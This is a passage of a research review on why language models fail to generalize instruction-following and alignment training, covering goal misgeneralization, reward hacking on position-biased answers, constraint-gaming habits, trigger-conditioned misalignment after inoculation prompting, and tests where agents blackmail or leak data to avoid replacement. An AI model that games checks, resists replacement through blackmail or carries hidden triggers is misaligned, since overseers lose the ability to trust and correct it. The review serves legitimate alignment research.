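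This is the best evidence for separating rules that a model overlooks from rules that it knows but breaks. On average across the paper's eight types of local rule, GPT-5.1 met about 77% of rules when it answered directly and 82% with the full method. It would have met about 94% if it had obeyed every rule its lists covered. Listing and checking therefore closed less than a third of the gap between 77% and 94%, which suggests that overlooking rules causes some failures but probably not most. The calculation is rough, since a list can mention a rule too vaguely to be useful. It also doesn't show whether the remaining failures come from lack of ability or from habit.

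The number of instructions matters too. Distyl AI tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to include a list of keywords. As the list grew, the models were more likely to follow the earlier instructions than the later ones. Each instruction was just to include a keyword, so misunderstanding can't easily explain why position mattered.

### Several values at once

Directives about values are harder to test because code can't check them. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) prompted ten models to express one or more values at particular strengths, such as strong support for tradition and mild support for independence. The values came from two psychological theories and from lists of duties and rights. The team measured strength by ranking each response against reference texts.

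Responses did not change evenly with the requested strength of a value, and when prompts combined values, a strongly requested one tended to dominate. A model may therefore follow two value instructions separately but fail to balance them when they are combined, much as robots failed to recombine familiar skills.

The prompts name the values directly, so the models probably didn't overlook them. But the results don't show whether the models lack the ability or learned in training to favor some values, and some failures may be unavoidable because certain values conflict. The measurements are also uncertain, since judges disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value in 29% of cases with rankings and 48% with direct ratings.

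### Trained habits and gains on other tests

Identifying a trained habit requires versions of the model from before and after training, which open models provide. In one clear example, *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFBench's companion constraints. The model's IFBench score rose from 27% to 43%, but its scores on two broader tests, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points. Its median response to validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some responses contained little except the required words.

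The IFBench paper had reported the same problem. One prompt asked what price would maximize a flower shop's profit and required certain keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and never answered the question. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after training. Adding a reward for quality raised the AlpacaEval score to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30, compared with 44.6 without that reward. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from neglecting the request, although the two training runs may also have differed in length.

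This habit is the opposite of ignoring the directive, and a model that has it passes a test that checks only constraints. Goldstein and colleagues avoided the collapse in length by also rewarding the requested content. However, their training raised the IFBench score by only 0.8 points, so it did little for the kind of new constraints IFBench tests.

They also tested recently released models on documents with many constraints. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each constraint applied to one section, but 0.71 when every constraint applied to the whole document. The much weaker GPT-5 nano also scored 0.71 with whole-document constraints, so something other than ability probably limits these scores. The cause may be constraints that contradict each other, since the process that generates them has no general check for conflicts.

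In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) found modest but more consistent gains on other tests. Their training data had 48 types of constraint, including style, plus math and science problems. For constraints that code can't check, they trained a reward model on the policy's own responses, using those written with the constraint in the prompt as positive examples and those written without it as negative examples.

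They trained eight models and tested each on five benchmarks whose constraints differed from those in training. Scores rose in 38 of the 40 comparisons. On the four benchmarks that use a 100-point scale, the average gain was about 3.0 points, compared with 6.5 on three benchmarks closer to the training data. The first gain is about 46% of the second, or 63% without IFEval, where gains were unusually large. Both figures are lower than the 80% to 89% retained with the safety configs, as one would expect for more distant tests, which included multi-turn conversations and instructions for agents. But the benchmarks differ in difficulty and changed the requests along with the constraints, so the comparison can't show how much a new directive alone reduces the gain.

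## Goal misgeneralization: when a wrong rule fits every training directive

A trained habit can override a directive even if every label in the training data is correct, because several rules may fit the data equally well and the model may learn one its developers did not intend. The first clear evidence came from video games, where researchers can move one object and watch what the agent does.

### The coin at the end of the level

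In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Only the coin had earned a reward, but "get the coin" and "go right" had worked equally well throughout training.

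This is goal misgeneralization, and they identify two preconditions for it. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some other goal must match the intended one in training but not in the new situation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the concept to any learning system and add that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a better prompt or a little more training would get it to pursue that goal. Otherwise, they count the case as a capability failure.

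Success rates alone can hide goal misgeneralization. A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's reward hardly changed, so it had been collecting coins that happened to be in its way. A language model can also satisfy directives by accident. For example, a model that always writes 40 words obeys every upper limit of 50 words or more. A test on held-out directives should therefore also measure how often the model's responses comply when the directive is missing from the prompt.

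A few counterexamples in training can correct an agent's goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, their agent became much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level taught the agent to find coins anywhere. But a little variation is not always enough. In a maze where the agent was rewarded for reaching cheese in the top right corner, it kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

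### Three rules that fit the same preferences

As with the reward models in GENIES, "obey the directive" and "produce what raters usually like" earn equal reward when the directive asks for something raters would have liked anyway. Label flips distinguish these two rules for the directives in training, but they don't rule out a third rule, which is to obey the kinds of directive that appeared in training and otherwise produce what raters usually like.

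| Rule | Training pairs without flips | Training pairs with flips | Held-out directives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the directive | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Produce what raters usually like | Correct | Often wrong | Correct only where the two agree |
| Obey familiar kinds of directive, otherwise produce what raters usually like | Correct | Correct | Correct only where the two agree |

The third rule is the hardest to detect, because it gets a perfect score on every training directive. It fails only on a new directive that conflicts with what raters usually like.

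Shah and colleagues give a language-model example in which a pattern overrides a written instruction. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for both values. The prompt also told the model to give the answer once it knew all the values. For the expression $6 + 2$, the model output "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The rule "ask at least one question first" fitted all ten examples as well as the stated instruction did.

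Their other language-model example is less certain. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training questions were mostly innocent, so informative answers were also harmless. But the labelers were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred answers like this, in which case the model learned their preferences correctly. A failure is goal misgeneralization only if the labels were right, which is hard to check when annotators often disagree.

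The definition does not predict which rule a model will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the opposite tendency in different mazes, so results from one setup may not predict results in another.

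Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find a colored shape, some of them in two stages with a different target in each, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they fitted a score to each object, much as the Bradley-Terry model scores responses. The agents' preferences were largely consistent, as the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as color, agents also learned to value the second goal's other feature less than they otherwise would have. If language models behave similarly, a strong habit of writing generally good answers could weaken what they learn about a directive whenever the habit and the directive predict the same label.

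### A mixture of conditional policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, study how training selects among such rules. They treat a model as a mixture of several fixed policies, and suppose that reinforcement learning changes how often each one appears but not what it does. If $x$ is the whole input, including any directive, and there are $N$ policies, the probability of response $y$ is

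$$\pi_w(y\mid x) = w_1\,\pi_1(y\mid x) + w_2\,\pi_2(y\mid x) + \dots + w_N\,\pi_N(y\mid x)$$

Each $\pi_i$ is a *conditional policy*, meaning that it may behave well on some kinds of input and badly on others. Training adjusts a number $\eta_i$ for each policy, and the policy's weight $w_i$ is its value of $e^{\eta_i}$ divided by the total of these values for all the policies, so the weights add up to 1. If $r_i$ is the policy's average reward on the training inputs, small steps of ordinary gradient ascent change $\eta_i$ at the rate

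$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R), \qquad \bar R = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when the rewards are not all equal, the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward shrinks toward zero. They also prove that in this case, if two policies tie for the highest reward and one starts out more likely, its lead keeps growing.

Suppose the policy "obey familiar kinds of directive" starts with weight 0.6 and "obey every directive" with 0.4, and they earn equal reward in training. If these are the only policies, both earn exactly the average, so neither $\eta$ changes and the weights stay the same. The first policy's lead grows only if there is also a worse policy to displace. Suppose a third policy, which writes careless answers, starts at 0.10 and the others start at 0.54 and 0.36, still a ratio of 1.5. By the time the careless policy has fallen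 to 0.01, the other two have reached about 0.70 and 0.29. The first is now 2.4 times as likely as the second, although the two always earned the same reward.

The reason is easiest to see with $v_i = e^{-\eta_i}$, which is small when a policy is likely. For two policies with equal rewards, $v$ falls at the same rate, so the difference between their values never changes. In the example, one falls from 1.85 to 0.68 and the other from 2.78 to 1.60, and the difference remains 0.93. The ratio of the weights is

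$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{v_2}{v_1} = 1 + \frac{v_2 - v_1}{v_1}$$

and it grows because $v_1$ shrinks while $v_2 - v_1$ stays fixed.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader eventually takes all the weight, but their equations imply that it does. The rates of change of the $\eta_i$ add up to zero, so as the $\eta_i of the worse policies fall without limit, the leader's $\eta_i$ must rise without limit. This takes a long time. For the leader to reach 90% of the weight in the example, the careless policy's weight would have to fall to about 0.02%, and by then almost no difference in reward remains to drive the change.

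The growing lead also depends on the update rule. Under natural gradient ascent, which adjusts each step for its effect on the model's probabilities, the ratio would stay at 1.5. The proof also doesn't cover DPO or a network whose policies themselves change during training. The effect isn't always harmful, since the same process favors "obey every directive" if that rule starts out more likely.

### Identical questions with different prefixes

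To test the idea, Barzdukas and colleagues built a model with two such policies, which they named Alice and Bob. They took multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset and gave each one the prefix "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly after prefix A and refuses after prefix B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", so the researchers could count how often each policy appeared.

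They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 1,500 responses, which covered both policies and both prefixes for each of 375 questions. The resulting model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. Then they applied reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with prefix A, and rewarded only correct answers, regardless of which name the model used.

Alice took over almost completely. Accuracy with prefix A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65, while accuracy with prefix B fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions were identical apart from the prefix, so lost knowledge of science can't explain the drop. When the team trained on prefix B instead, Bob took over and accuracy with prefix A fell to 0.

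The effect also appeared in other models and other versions of the task. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

| Version | Inputs used in reinforcement learning | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
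| Two kinds of question, no prefix | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| English or Chinese reasoning instead of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

The version without prefixes used science questions for one policy and reading comprehension for the other, so the model could distinguish the tasks only by their content. In the last version, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The reward did not depend on the language, yet after training on prefix B, the share of responses with Chinese reasoning also rose from 40% to 95% on prefix A. Selecting a policy for one behavior therefore also selected its other behaviors.

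These prefixes don't ask for anything, so they are not directives. But the results suggest that training on some directives could make a model worse at following others that require the same abilities. Gallego's training without label flips had a similar effect on ordinary models.

### Six task groups and four years

A larger version had six prefixes, A to F, and 20 policies, one for each possible choice of three prefixes. Each policy answered questions with its three prefixes and refused the rest. Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model on A, D and F. Only one policy answered all three, while nine answered two, nine answered one, and one answered none. The policy that answered all three became dominant. Accuracy rose to about 60% on A, D and F and fell to 0 on B, C and E.

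Training on directives about length, tone and layout might select a policy that follows only those three kinds. Adding more kinds eliminates more of these narrow policies, but a policy that follows only the directives in the training set always remains possible.

The last version used years as prefixes. One policy answered questions marked 2024 and refused later years, another answered up to 2025, and the third up to 2026. In the fine-tuning data, the three policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the responses, respectively. After reinforcement learning on questions marked 2025, the policy that stopped at 2025 appeared 81% of the time. After a second round on questions marked 2026, the policy that stopped at 2026 appeared 96% of the time. Each round corrected the responses for the year it covered, but accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at 0.

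The first round also offers a rough check on the second mathematical result. The policy that stopped at 2025 and the one that stopped at 2026 could earn the same reward on questions marked 2025. The 2025 policy had three times as much data as the 2026 policy, and after training it was at least four times as likely. This is consistent with its lead growing during reinforcement learning, though the ratio just beforehand may not have been exactly three to one.

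Developers who fix failures one directive at a time could face the same problem. If users report that a model ignores requests for sources, the developer can add such requests to the training data and see the failure disappear. The developer still would not know whether the model had learned to follow new directives in general or only this one more kind.

### Installed policies and natural ones

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers installed the competing policies on purpose. Nobody had shown that ordinary training produces anything like Alice and Bob. Barzdukas and colleagues accept that their setup is artificial and small, and found it hard to make several parts of it more natural at once. They present it as an "existence proof" that a model can succeed in training and still fail to generalize in structured ways, and as a testbed for methods of predicting when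 this will happen.

This is a fair reply, but an existence proof doesn't show how often the failure occurs. A limitation that matters even more for directives is that none of the mixtures contained a policy that answered everything, so selecting among the installed policies could not produce the intended behavior. The experiments do show that reinforcement learning did not build a general policy out of narrow ones, even though the model only had to stop refusing. But a pretrained language model usually has some general tendency to follow instructions. This tendency would earn the same reward as the narrow policies on the training directives, and it might well be stronger than them at the start of training.

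In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. This makes conditional policies more plausible, since they require a model to tell contexts apart, but a model that can do so does not necessarily have a policy that depends on the difference.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which nobody installed a policy. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 math problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models on them with GRPO. In one version the correct answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. Every reward was accurate in both versions, but in the first a model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by choosing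 A.

On 135 new questions with the correct answer in varied positions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after the varied training. After the one-sided training, it scored 26%, close to guessing, and chose A 99% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B also fell close to guessing, but the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Training can therefore produce a wrong rule that fits the data perfectly without anyone deliberately installing it, but it doesn't always do so. Size alone did not determine which models were vulnerable. The larger Qwen2.5 models may have been less affected because a model that already solves nearly every problem gains little extra reward by always choosing A.

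The wrong rule also spread to other subjects and was hard to remove. On a small set of 50 questions from subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after one-sided training, compared with 27% after varied training. Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with varied positions. Some recovered on math, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on the other subjects. Correcting a dataset late may fix a model's behavior on the trained directives but leave the old rule in place elsewhere.

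### Training on the cases where rules disagree

The most direct remedy is to train on cases where the intended rule and alternative rules lead to different behavior. This worked in CoinRun, but only because the researchers knew to move the coin. Developers who train a model on directives have to guess which alternative rules it might learn.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) try to find such cases automatically. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall more than $C$ short of the best true score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average score. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere.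 For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, this policy's average score is at most 0.01 below the best, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best may produce it. If every level after deployment is distinguishing, the same policy could score 0.8 below the best on each one.

Their alternative uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the policy's actual score:

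$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level and $V$ the expected score. An adversary, which is another part of the training program, chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ that gives the current policy the highest average regret, and the policy trains to reduce it:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[G(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

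A perfect policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of this objective has at most $\varepsilon$ regret on any level the adversary could have chosen. Its average regret over any mix of those levels is also at most $\varepsilon$. The guarantee does not cover other levels.

The experiments used three small grid worlds with a mouse. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another, usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse earned rewards for opening chests, but training levels had so few keys that collecting every key was a good strategy. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels failed in the corner and chest tasks until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, while 1% was enough in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest version, which could also edit levels and calculate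 each level's best possible score exactly, worked in all three tasks even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

This exact calculation is rarely available. A more realistic version estimates the best possible score from the agent's highest score so far. In the chest task, the method that edits levels did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did. High scores on distinguishing levels were hard to reach by chance, so the estimate missed much of the agent's regret. The method also cannot emphasize cases it never encounters. When the original mix had no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create some.

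One could adapt this method by generating many directives, sampling several responses to each, and training more on the directives where the best response scores far above the average. The weakness from the chest task would carry over. If a model gives proper sources in only 0.1% of its responses, eight samples include a properly sourced one less than 1% of the time, so the gap is usually zero even though the model is failing. A large gap may also mean only that the judge scores that directive inconsistently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on the unusual levels, but reward models are often least reliable on new directives.

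Other remedies have less evidence. *CoinRun* describes an agent that generalized to the right goal after it continued learning on test levels without rewards. The equivalent for instruction-conditioned training would be to let a model learn from new directives that nobody has labeled. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the data and asking a person when they disagree, though this could lead to too many questions. Barzdukas and colleagues recommend developing ways to supervise a much wider range of tasks and removing unnecessary clues about the date from prompts.

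### Tests with conflicting cues

A developer has to know whether a model has the wrong aim or lacks an ability before choosing a remedy. More practice can help with a missing ability, but practice on the same kind of data may strengthen a wrong aim. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. On paths they had constructed in a grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit to one that led efficiently to the wrong place, and 7% to one that mostly wandered. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

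A simpler test puts two cues in conflict and records where the agent ends up when it fails. An agent that can't find its way ends up in many different places, whereas one with the wrong goal reliably reaches the wrong object. Langosco and colleagues used this approach to identify the CoinRun agent's goal more precisely. They made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent kept going through the wall in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

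The math experiment applies the same logic to language models. A model that had forgotten how to do math would spread its wrong answers over all the options, but the affected models mostly chose A. A model judge also found that, after one-sided training, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the correct answer and then selected a wrong option in 66% of responses, compared with 6% after varied training. A stricter check, which only compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, lowered the 66% to 19%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both measurements show that the model could often still solve the problem. For the smallest model in each family, the judge found this mismatch at least as often after varied training as after one-sided training, so the mismatch provides little evidence about those models.

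Swapping the cues also rules out a preference for the content itself. Mishra and colleagues gave the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B, so it was choosing by position.

To apply the test to a directive, suppose a model usually writes long answers with headings, and the held-out directive is "Answer in one plain sentence". The developer could examine how the model's answers break the directive, and separately check whether the model can write one plain sentence on the same topics when the user asks for a one-sentence summary.

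| Failures under the directive | Separate check of ability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly long answers with headings | Succeeds | Wrong aim |
| Varied, such as two sentences or a fragment | Fails | Capability failure |
| Mostly long answers with headings | Fails | Unclear |
| Varied | Succeeds | Unreliable execution, or a misread directive |

The third row is unclear because a model may fall back on its usual style when it can't do what the directive asks. Training the model on a few examples of the directive can help settle this. If the model then succeeds, it probably already had the ability, as seemed to be the case for most failures in GENIES. The examples must be few because enough training would teach the ability even to a model that lacked it.

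## How earlier training and stated reasons change what a model generalizes

In the mixture experiments, when several rules earned the same reward, the model tended to learn the one it was already more inclined to follow. Earlier training creates that inclination, so two models can train on the same data, including the same directives, and still respond differently to a new directive.

### Two explanations for one set of preferences

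Model spec midtraining, a technique from 2026, trains a model on synthetic documents about its *spec*, a description of how it should behave and why. This stage comes after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of that behavior.

Its developers first tried it on preferences about cheese. They wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec's reason was a liking for affordable things, and the other's was a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second moved toward pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

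As a control, the developers replaced the cheese conversations with general instruction data. Models trained this way generalized less, so the documents alone don't explain the whole effect. The cheese data strengthened whichever value the documents had linked to it.

Preference data about instructions can be ambiguous in the same way. If the shorter response is always preferred when an instruction sets a maximum length, a model's earlier training may determine whether it learns to obey the limit or simply to write less.

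The developers also tested whether models would take harmful actions as a company's email agent, such as leaking data to avoid replacement. Fine-tuning used only single-turn conversations. With the documents added, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on responses with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With many more reasoned examples, Qwen3-32B nearly caught up without the documents.

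One experiment tested whether reasons matter more than detail by comparing three specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added reasons, and the third added subrules of about the same total length as the reasons. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but reasons worked better at preventing models from reinterpreting their rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules.

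### A few conflicting examples

The effect of midtraining can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose a ship for each trading run. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter, others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both motives led to the same ship in the ambiguous fine-tuning data, but to different ships in the test cases. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the motive in its documents.

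| Motive in the documents | After ambiguous examples only | After 2% of examples favored the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The effect of 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) outweighed that of 190 million tokens of midtraining. Similarly, in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels changed the agent's goal. A small share of label flips might therefore displace a wrong rule that earlier training favors, though a small share of wrong labels could displace the right rule just as effectively.

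In conversation, the two charter-trained models explained and endorsed the charter about equally often, although one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. Testing a model's choices is evidently a better way to find out which rule it follows than asking it.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, while the fine-tuning examples required only five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time after training on the charter documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the team replaced demonstrations of those two clauses in the documents with descriptions. Complying with the two clauses is a harder test than following a held-out directive in the prompt, because the model had to recall the clauses from training.

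### Reasons in the training responses

In similar work at Anthropic, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, in simulated dilemmas. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate of bad actions only from 22% to 15%.

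They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to be transparent and respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation more openly. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

A dataset that resembled the test much less did as well with only 3 million tokens. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to choose an action itself. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of Claude's intended character and values. Without that step, the rate was 19%, close to no improvement.

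Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone are often not enough and that a model should also learn why an action is right. Their comparisons support this, but the rewritten responses may also have been clearer, more careful or more consistent. A cleaner test would keep the advice the same and remove only the reasons.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. A large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a smaller model the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues found that the benefit persisted less. Charter documents raised charter-following over a control model by 34 points with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning.

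The difference in rewards may explain the disagreement. Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, whereas the trading task rewarded both motives equally. Under the mixture equations, equal rewards should preserve any existing lead, yet about three quarters of the charter's advantage was missing. Reinforcement learning probably changed the model's component policies as well as their weights in the mixture.

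### Requesting the unwanted behavior during training

An explanation can also go in the training prompt. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to produce an unwanted behavior that is already present in the training responses, then leaves it out at test time.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model learned both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English once the prompt was removed, though it still often used capitals. When the training prompt requested capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

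This is probably because the model has less to learn when the prompt already requests the behavior. Suppose a model would write a particular Spanish answer with probability 0.01 under a neutral prompt and 0.95 under a prompt that requests Spanish. The log loss is 4.6 nats in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so training with the second prompt should do little to make Spanish more likely in general.

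This explanation implies that the effect depends on what the model already associates with the prompt. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish under the prompt "You are Bob." Training the model again on Spanish answers under that prompt then suppressed Spanish elsewhere about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did. The prompt did not have this effect before the model learned the association. A second invented name, associated with capital letters, had a weaker effect.

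Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found supporting evidence in other tasks, including code written to pass only the visible tests. Prompts that produced more of the bad behavior before training usually prevented more of it afterward, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. Unrelated instructions were much less effective. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

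These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the explanation doesn't directly apply to DPO. At the start of DPO, the model and its reference copy are identical, so every pair has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, whatever the directive. This starting loss stays the same even if the prompt makes the preferred response likely. Inoculation might still work with preference pairs, but it would have to be tested separately.

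### Directives that act as triggers

A model trained with inoculation can still show the bad behavior when the prompt is present. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time with the training prompt. Models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time without a system prompt. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, which is the opposite of what a model following it as an instruction would do.

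The effect varied greatly in strength between training runs. A different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger, which worked only with very similar wording.

In a small 2026 experiment with prompts that contained no request, a researcher fine-tuned a Qwen model on harmful medical advice under the system prompt "[FLAMINGO BURRITO]". On other subjects, the model behaved almost normally without this phrase, but with it the model was as misaligned as one trained on the same advice in the ordinary way. On medical questions, it gave bad advice with or without the phrase. Explicitly requesting bad medical advice in the prompt prevented significant misalignment in every condition.

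So the nonsense phrase seems to have redirected the behavior, while the explicit request prevented the model from learning it. But each condition had only one training run. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless trigger did not prevent broad misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, so the result may depend on the model or the data.

In directive-conditioned preference training, good scores on trained directives cannot distinguish an instruction from a trigger. Changing the directive can.

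| Change at test time | If the model follows the meaning | If the directive is a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it | Behavior stays | Behavior may weaken or disappear |
| Negate it | Behavior stops | Behavior may continue |
| Keep some words but request something unrelated | Behavior stops | Behavior may continue |

A model's internal state under a prompt can predict whether that prompt will trigger a trained behavior better than the prompt's wording does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured broad misalignment after training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Qwen2.5-7B's average misalignment rate was 1.2% when tested with no prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. They compared the model's internal state under many test prompts with its average state during training. This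 similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompt texts. For a habit of writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24.

Kwon and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove the internal state causes the behavior. Still, a directive that looks new to a developer may put the model in almost the same state as a training directive does.

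Marking a setting with an invented word does not guarantee that a behavior will be better confined to that setting. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a new token to mark a quarantined setting. Including the token in a prompt raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on one test. Negated prompts and ordinary synonyms often triggered the misaligned behavior too, though its strength varied widely between runs.

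Training on more varied prompts can narrow the range of prompts that trigger a habit. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used data in which 95% of responses mixed a wanted and an unwanted habit. They kept the inoculation prompt on those responses and gave the clean 5% varied prompts that didn't request the unwanted habit, including negations of the inoculation prompt. They sampled the clean responses often enough to make up 25% of training.

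The unwanted habit became rarer under every family of prompts that did not request it, including families absent from training. A control that repeated the same examples equally often, but always under the inoculation prompt, did worse on average, so varying the prompts helped beyond just repeating clean examples. Errors in selecting the clean examples were harmful because responses with the unwanted habit then appeared under ordinary prompts.

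### Predicting which other values will change

If wording is a poor guide to the side effects of training, developers need another way to predict them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) built 49 preference datasets of 4,000 pairs. Each dataset favored one value from Anthropic's constitution. They trained four base models on each dataset with DPO, producing 196 models, and measured how strongly each model acted on 66 values.

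Let $a$ be how often the original model acts on value $v_2$, and $a'$ how often it does so after training on $v_1$. Their measure of generalization is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[8pt]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

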